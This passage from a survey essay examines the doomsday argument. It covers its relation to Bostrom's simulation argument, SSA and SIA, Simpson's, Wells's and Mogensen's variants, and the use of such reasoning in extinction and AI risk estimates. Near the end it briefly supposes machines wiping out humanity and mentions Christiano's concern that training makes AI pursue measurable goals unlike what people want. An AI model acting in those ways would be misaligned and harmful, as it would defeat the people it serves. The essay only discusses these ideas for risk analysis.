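Richmond also reformulated the Corollary as an objection to Bostrom's Simulation Argument. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and asks how many conscious simulations an advanced civilisation could run. He estimated that simulating the mental history of humankind would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a planet might perform 10^42 operations a second, so it could run the simulation using less than a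 millionth of its capacity for one second.

Let p be the fraction of civilisations like ours that reach this "posthuman" stage, i the fraction of those that are interested in simulating their ancestors, and n the average number of simulations that each interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then

p × i × n / (p × i × n + 1)

Suppose only one civilisation in a thousand reaches the posthuman stage, only one in a thousand of those is interested, and each interested civilisation runs a billion simulations. The product is 1,000, so about 99.9 per cent of people with experiences like ours are simulated. Since n could be far larger than a billion, Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things must be true:

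- Almost no civilisations like ours reach the posthuman stage.
- Almost no posthuman civilisations run many simulations of their ancestors.
- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The simulation argument doesn't establish which of its three options is true. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), Bostrom gives the third a "substantial probability" but says we have no very strong evidence for or against any of them.

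The third option depends on what Bostrom calls the bland indifference principle. If a fraction x of people with experiences like ours are simulated, and we have no information about which group we are in, our credence that we are simulated should be x. Richmond's calculation about Hell has the same form, with the damned in place of the simulated. Birch (2013), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, makes a complaint similar to Richmond's about selective trust, arguing that Bostrom needs us to know more about the true physical limits of computation than about what we are made of.

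Bostrom answers a related objection in his FAQ. If we are in a simulation, the third option is true. If we aren't, our evidence about computers is reliable, and the original reasoning shows that one of the three options is probably true. This is a good defence of the three-way choice. It also shows a difference from the Solarian case, since someone who trusts their ordinary evidence has reason to expect more powerful computers, but no reason to believe that there are 100 billion souls in the Sun. In *Simulation expectation*, Thomas (2021) offers a new argument that we are probably simulated. The later version starts from the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people that you should expect if you are not simulated.

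### Which argument is stronger?

In *Why Doomsday arguments are better than simulation arguments* (2017, first published online in March 2016), Richmond argues that we should resist Bostrom's conclusions, especially if we sympathise with doomsday or anthropic reasoning. He begins with an argument from posterior probabilities that he calls a "Doomsday lottery", then suggests ways to reach anti-simulation conclusions from weaker assumptions. He claims that these arguments use more robust reference classes than Bostrom's, don't rely on principles of indifference, and take better account of our total evidence. He ranks doomsday arguments above the Simulation Argument on probabilistic, epistemic and metaphysical grounds, but holds that anthropic reasoning "can (and should) refrain from embracing either".

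The two arguments also conflict to some extent. Bostrom notes that evidence of hazards that destroy nearly every advanced civilisation would make the first of his three options more probable and the other two less so. Someone who accepts the doomsday shift may therefore have less reason to think they are simulated. The connection is loose, though, because humanity could survive for a very long time without becoming posthuman.

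Others rank the arguments the opposite way. Bostrom (2003) says that the doomsday argument needs a much stronger and more controversial premise than his simulation argument does. Under that premise, we reason as if we were random members of the whole human race, past and future, even though we know we live in the early twenty-first century. The simulation argument's bland indifference principle applies only when we have no information about which group we are in. Lewis (2013) goes further, concluding in *The doomsday argument and the simulation argument* that the simulation argument succeeds and the doomsday argument fails.

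Bostrom's point is strong, and Richmond has some sympathy with it. In his interview with Richard Marshall for *3:AM*, he said he had "a lot of sympathy with Carter and Leslie's general methods". But he also saw merit in the criticisms that doomsday reasoning selectively discounts what we know about our place in history, and that it treats us as randomly drawn humans though it is hard to make sense of such a draw.

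A standard answer to the worry about the draw is that SSA is about rational credence. Bostrom (2001) gives this answer in *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument*, where he doubts that anyone has a well-defined objective chance of being born at a particular rank. Richmond made a similar distinction in 2008, when he described the argument's probabilities as personal degrees of belief. The answer removes the need for a literal lottery of births, but it doesn't explain why our credences should behave as if there had been one.

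The worry about discounting evidence is harder to reconcile with Richmond's insistence in 2008 that the argument doesn't require us to discard any of our evidence. One way to reconcile the two is to separate the steps of the calculation. You set aside your knowledge of when you live to work out the likelihood of your birth rank, then bring that knowledge back as the evidence that produces the shift. The finished calculation includes all your evidence, but a critic can still ask why you should have set any of it aside. Richmond told Marshall that people who accept anthropic reasoning needn't follow either the doomsday argument or the Simulation Argument "terribly far".

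## Use in estimates of extinction and AI risk

Researchers often try to estimate existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and a few of their estimates come from the doomsday argument. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They graded ten methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy. The doomsday argument and its relatives scored High for accessibility and Very Low on the other three criteria.

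Beard and colleagues still see a possible use for the doomsday argument. Evidence about extinction is so sparse that the prior has an unusually large influence on the result, so a better prior would help. This use assumes that the argument improves the prior, which its critics deny.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied in the institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He found that methods that are easier to use tend to give poorer results, and the doomsday argument's scores fit that pattern. He also split the risk from an event such as nuclear war into the chance that it happens and the chance that it would then cause civilisation to collapse, neither of which the doomsday argument provides. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted the trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but thought researchers could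 easily do better on both.

### Estimates from Wells and Simpson

According to Popescu (2009), the physicist Willard Wells believes that his statistical model predicts with unprecedented accuracy when humanity will collapse. According to a review quoted by his publisher, Wells reasons in his book *Apocalypse When?* first from the rates of random hazards and then from our record of survival. Michael Aird, who had not read the book, lists Wells's figure in his 2020 database of risk estimates as a 0.3 to 0.4 per cent chance of extinction a year.

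Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, arrived at 0.2 per cent a year, almost entirely from two counts of births. He assumes that about 100 billion people have been born so far, more than the 60 billion used elsewhere in the debate, and that 140 million more are born each year. If r is the number born so far, the chance that humanity ends before another B births is

B / (B + r)

The formula gives a 0.14 per cent chance of extinction over one year's births. Simpson allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction in the count of past births, which raises the figure to about 0.17 per cent, close to the one he published. The chance of extinction reaches one half after another 100 billion births, or about 700 years. The formula does not account for weapons or diseases, so it gives the same estimate in a nuclear crisis as in a quiet year.

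Simpson's own figure for the rest of this century is 13 per cent. Beard and colleagues report 20 per cent for a century, which is 0.2 per cent a year without compounding, and Aird reports 18 per cent, which includes compounding. Simpson calls the result a "global catastrophic risk" in some places and a risk of extinction in others. The calculation concerns the last human birth, so it does not cover a catastrophe that leaves survivors.

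The table lists three estimates that draw on doomsday reasoning and four that rest mainly on judgement. Those four come from the astronomer Martin Rees, a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks, the philosopher Toby Ord and users of the forecasting site Metaculus. The last column gives Aird's conversions, rounded.

| Estimate | As stated | Per century |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Extinction within five centuries: 30% or more | 7% |
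| Wells, 2009 | Extinction: 0.3–0.4% a year | 30% |
| Simpson, 2016 | Global catastrophe or extinction: 0.2% a year | 18% |
| Rees, 2003 | Our civilisation fails to survive the century: 50% | 51% |
| Conference survey, 2008 | Extinction before 2100: 19% | 20% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120: about 1 in 6 | 17% |
| Metaculus median, 2019 | No humans alive in 2100: 1% | 1% |

The doomsday figures fall within the range of the other estimates, but this doesn't confirm either set. Simpson's formula would have given 0.2 per cent whatever the dangers were, and Aird warns that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers.

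Richmond's survey has had little visible influence on this work. Beard and colleagues don't cite it in their text or notes, but Simpson cites it to disagree with it. He compares forecasting the lifespan of our species with forecasting your own, and quotes Richmond's remark that the cases differ because "data about lifespans is in plentiful supply". Simpson replies that you can use other people's lifespans to predict your own only if you assume you are typical, so both forecasts need the same assumption. That is true, but the forecasts still differ in the data available, since we have records of billions of human lives and none of another civilisation's.

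The survey raised a point for Simpson to answer, but there is no sign that it changed his estimate. The wider debate has had much more influence, since his formula is a version of the doomsday argument and he spends much of the paper defending it against the self-indication assumption (SIA).

### Does Simpson escape the self-indication objection?

SIA normally cancels the doomsday shift. Simpson claims that his result holds with or without SIA, because we are uncertain about the size of other civilisations as well as our own. He pictures each civilisation as an urn, with a numbered ball for each member. Someone pours all the balls together and draws one, and its number is 3. Suppose there were 20 balls and ten urns, arranged in one of three ways:

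- Each urn held two balls. The draw rules this out.
- Five urns held between three and five balls each, and the rest were empty. Five balls then had the number 3.
- One urn held all 20 balls. Only one ball then had the number 3.

The draw favours the five modest urns over the single large one by five to one, even though the total number of balls is the same. In general, an urn with N balls is N times as likely to supply the ball, but the chance of drawing any particular number from it is 1/N. These factors cancel, leaving a factor of 1/μ, where μ is the average number of balls in an urn. A low number is therefore evidence that civilisations are usually small, and that ours probably is too. SIA favours universes with more observers, but a universe can have more observers by having more civilisations instead of bigger ones. Simpson concludes that SIA makes no difference to the forecast. With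 a power law for the sizes of civilisations and a vague prior for the smallest size, he gets a posterior proportional to 1/N², the same as Gott's.

This works only if the total number of observers is independent of how large civilisations grow. Suppose instead that civilisations arise on a million planets, and that each produces either 200 billion people or 200 trillion. The universe with large civilisations then has a thousand times as many observers, so SIA favours it by a factor of a thousand. This cancels the factor of 1/μ, so the doomsday shift disappears again. This second assumption seems more natural, because the number of planets on which intelligent life arises shouldn't depend on how long it lasts.

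Simpson has a better point against people who combine SIA with a vague 1/N prior. If they cap the total number of people at 10^100, SIA makes them 99 per cent sure that the total lies between 10^98 and 10^100. Learning any ordinary birth rank would barely change that. But this counts against the vague prior as much as against SIA.

The choice of principle can affect the estimate more than anything we know about the hazards. Suppose the prior probability of early extinction is 10 per cent, and a thousand times as many people will ever live if we avoid it. Under SSA without SIA, the odds of early extinction rise from 1:9 to 1,000:9, a probability of about 99 per cent. With SIA added, the probability stays at 10 per cent.

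Under SSA alone, the probability of early extinction also depends on how large the long future would be. If humanity would otherwise be only ten times more numerous, the same 10 per cent prior rises to 53 per cent. Richmond compared the argument to a lever, with the imagined size of the future as the lever's length. A breakthrough in spaceflight that made a much larger future possible, but left the 10 per cent prior unchanged, would make early extinction look more likely.

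### Being unusually important

*Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) cites Richmond's survey as an overview of the objections to the doomsday argument, then proposes a variant meant to survive SIA. The variant starts from a person's importance instead of their birth rank. Mogensen measures importance by the largest expected difference, for good or ill, that any action open to the person would make to the value of human history. Carl Sagan called our era "the time of perils" because humanity can now destroy itself but hasn't yet spread to other planets, which would make it much safer. If Sagan was right, people alive today can affect whether an enormous future happens.

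We are probably in the top 0.01 per cent of all people by importance if humanity survives this period, but only in about the top 10 per cent if it dies out soon. Being in the top 10 per cent would be much less surprising, so our importance seems to be evidence for early extinction. In Mogensen's example, the total number of humans is either 100 billion or 100 trillion, and the same 10 billion people are highly important in both cases. If the smaller total has a prior probability of 5 per cent, then under SSA our importance raises that probability to 98 per cent.

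The arithmetic is the same as for birth ranks. What is new is the claim that SIA can't cancel the shift, for which Mogensen argues in four steps:

1. SIA favours the larger total by a factor of a thousand.
2. You know that you are "here now", at a place and moment that exactly one person occupies on either hypothesis. Under SSA, this favours the smaller total by a factor of a thousand and cancels the effect of SIA, as in Monton's version of the argument.
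3. As Bradley objected to Monton, this already tells you that you are among the first 100 billion people. Your exact birth rank then adds nothing, so the original doomsday argument fails.
4. Knowing that you are "here now" doesn't tell you that you are important. When you learn that you are, the evidence favours the smaller total again, and SIA has already been used up.

The numbers in the example don't support the last step. By the third step, you already know you are among the first 100 billion people. Of those, 10 billion are highly important whether or not humanity survives, so your chance of being one of them is 10 per cent on either hypothesis. Learning that you are important therefore can't favour the smaller total any further.

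Mogensen suggests that anyone who accepts the argument can avoid its conclusion by doubting that we have much influence over the long-run future. If nothing we do can change the odds of extinction, we aren't especially important and there is nothing surprising to explain. Supposing that the risk never falls doesn't help, because at 15 per cent a century, extinction would be more likely than not within 450 years. Mogensen leans towards doubting our influence, but doesn't know whether this would make reducing extinction risk a lower priority.

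### Combining the argument with other evidence

Leslie meant the argument to correct estimates that people had already made from evidence. In *Risking human extinction* (1999), he expected those who accept the argument to "re-estimate the size of the threats to humankind".

Northcott tests this idea by imagining an asteroid that astronomers calculate has a 50 per cent chance of hitting the Earth within days. A collision would kill everyone. Northcott takes the doomsday argument to imply that humanity probably has much longer than a few days left. Its defenders must then either lower the 50 per cent estimate, which contradicts well-established science, or keep it and accept that the argument has added nothing.

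Northcott calls the first problem "trumping", because the astronomers' observations override whatever we believed beforehand. He makes the problem worse by adding a second asteroid, which has a 50 per cent chance of hitting Mars. Humanity's survival doesn't depend on Mars, so a defender would have to give different probabilities to two collisions with the same physical evidence. In another version, a single quantum event with a 50 per cent chance of each outcome decides whether the Earth survives, and the defender has to assign a different probability from the one given by physical law.

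On Leslie's version, the shift would go the other way. If the asteroid hits, the total number of humans stays at about 60 billion. If it misses and the total would otherwise reach 600 billion, our birth rank is ten times as likely given a collision, so the probability of a collision rises from 50 to 91 per cent. The dilemma remains after this correction, because raising the astronomers' figure is as hard to defend as lowering it. Adelstein's nuclear device raises the same problem for SSA.

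Northcott allows defenders one reply, which is to use the doomsday argument to set the prior before considering any evidence. The argument's effect on the final estimate then depends on how certain each estimate is. Suppose the astronomers' estimate is 0.5 and the doomsday estimate is 0.001. If the two are equally certain, an average weighted by certainty gives about 0.25. If the doomsday estimate has a hundred times the standard deviation of the astronomers', it gets one ten-thousandth of the weight and the average is 0.49995. On the actual question of how long humanity will last, Northcott suspects that the mass of evidence about asteroids, volcanoes, wars and past extinctions has already outweighed any such prior.

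This kind of averaging suits Gott's version better than Leslie's, which multiplies the odds instead of offering a second estimate. But McCutcheon's reconstruction of Carter supports a similar conclusion. It holds that our birth rank adds nothing once we know the chance of early extinction, so the argument would not change the estimate of the asteroid's risk but could still change estimates for poorly understood dangers.

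### Anthropic reasoning and AI

Artificial intelligence is a danger of that kind. Beard and colleagues found that every source on AI in their review relied at least partly on subjective opinion, and they recommended more structured ways of questioning experts. The estimates in Aird's database range from 0.05 per cent to 50 per cent, though they don't all measure the same thing. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from one in 100 billion to one in ten.

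The doomsday argument can't be used to work out how much of the extinction risk comes from AI. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 at about 10 per cent from AI and 3 per cent from engineered pandemics. If either would end humanity after about the same total number of births, the argument multiplies the odds of each, relative to survival, by the same factor, so AI remains about three times as likely as engineered pandemics to be the cause.

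AI also revives the reference class problem. Suppose machines wipe us out and trillions of conscious machines follow. If they belong to our reference class, the total number of observers is huge and the doomsday argument makes this outcome less probable. If they don't, our reference class ends early and the argument makes the outcome more probable. Simpson's forecast covers all future observers on Earth, not just *Homo sapiens*, so on his approach the argument would lower the probability of a takeover that left the planet full of conscious machines.

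A less disputed kind of anthropic reasoning concerns gaps in the historical record. If an asteroid had prevented humans from evolving, nobody would be here to notice, so our survival is weak evidence that such impacts are rare. Beard and colleagues note that most estimates ignore this effect, though Max Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it when they estimated the danger from particle physics experiments.

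Carl Shulman and Bostrom considered a related effect in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Some people had argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it before long. But observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rarely it evolves elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that this objection can be answered completely or in part, depending on which anthropic principles are correct. SIA helps answer it because SIA favours theories on which intelligence evolves often. The progress of AI since 2012 is much more direct evidence of how hard AI is to build.

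Other warnings about AI are based on how developers train it. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that training makes AI systems better at pursuing goals people can measure, which may differ from what people want. According to Aird's database, he also estimated that year that the risk of failing to align AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10 per cent, and said he had made the number up.

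A risk estimate based on how AI models are trained is a guess, but researchers can check the reasoning behind it by studying how models behave, and developers can respond by changing the training. Nothing comparable would test or reduce a risk inferred from birth ranks alone. Someone who accepts the self-sampling assumption but not the self-indication assumption could still take an extinction estimate based on AI training as a prior and raise it, while someone who accepts both would not change it.
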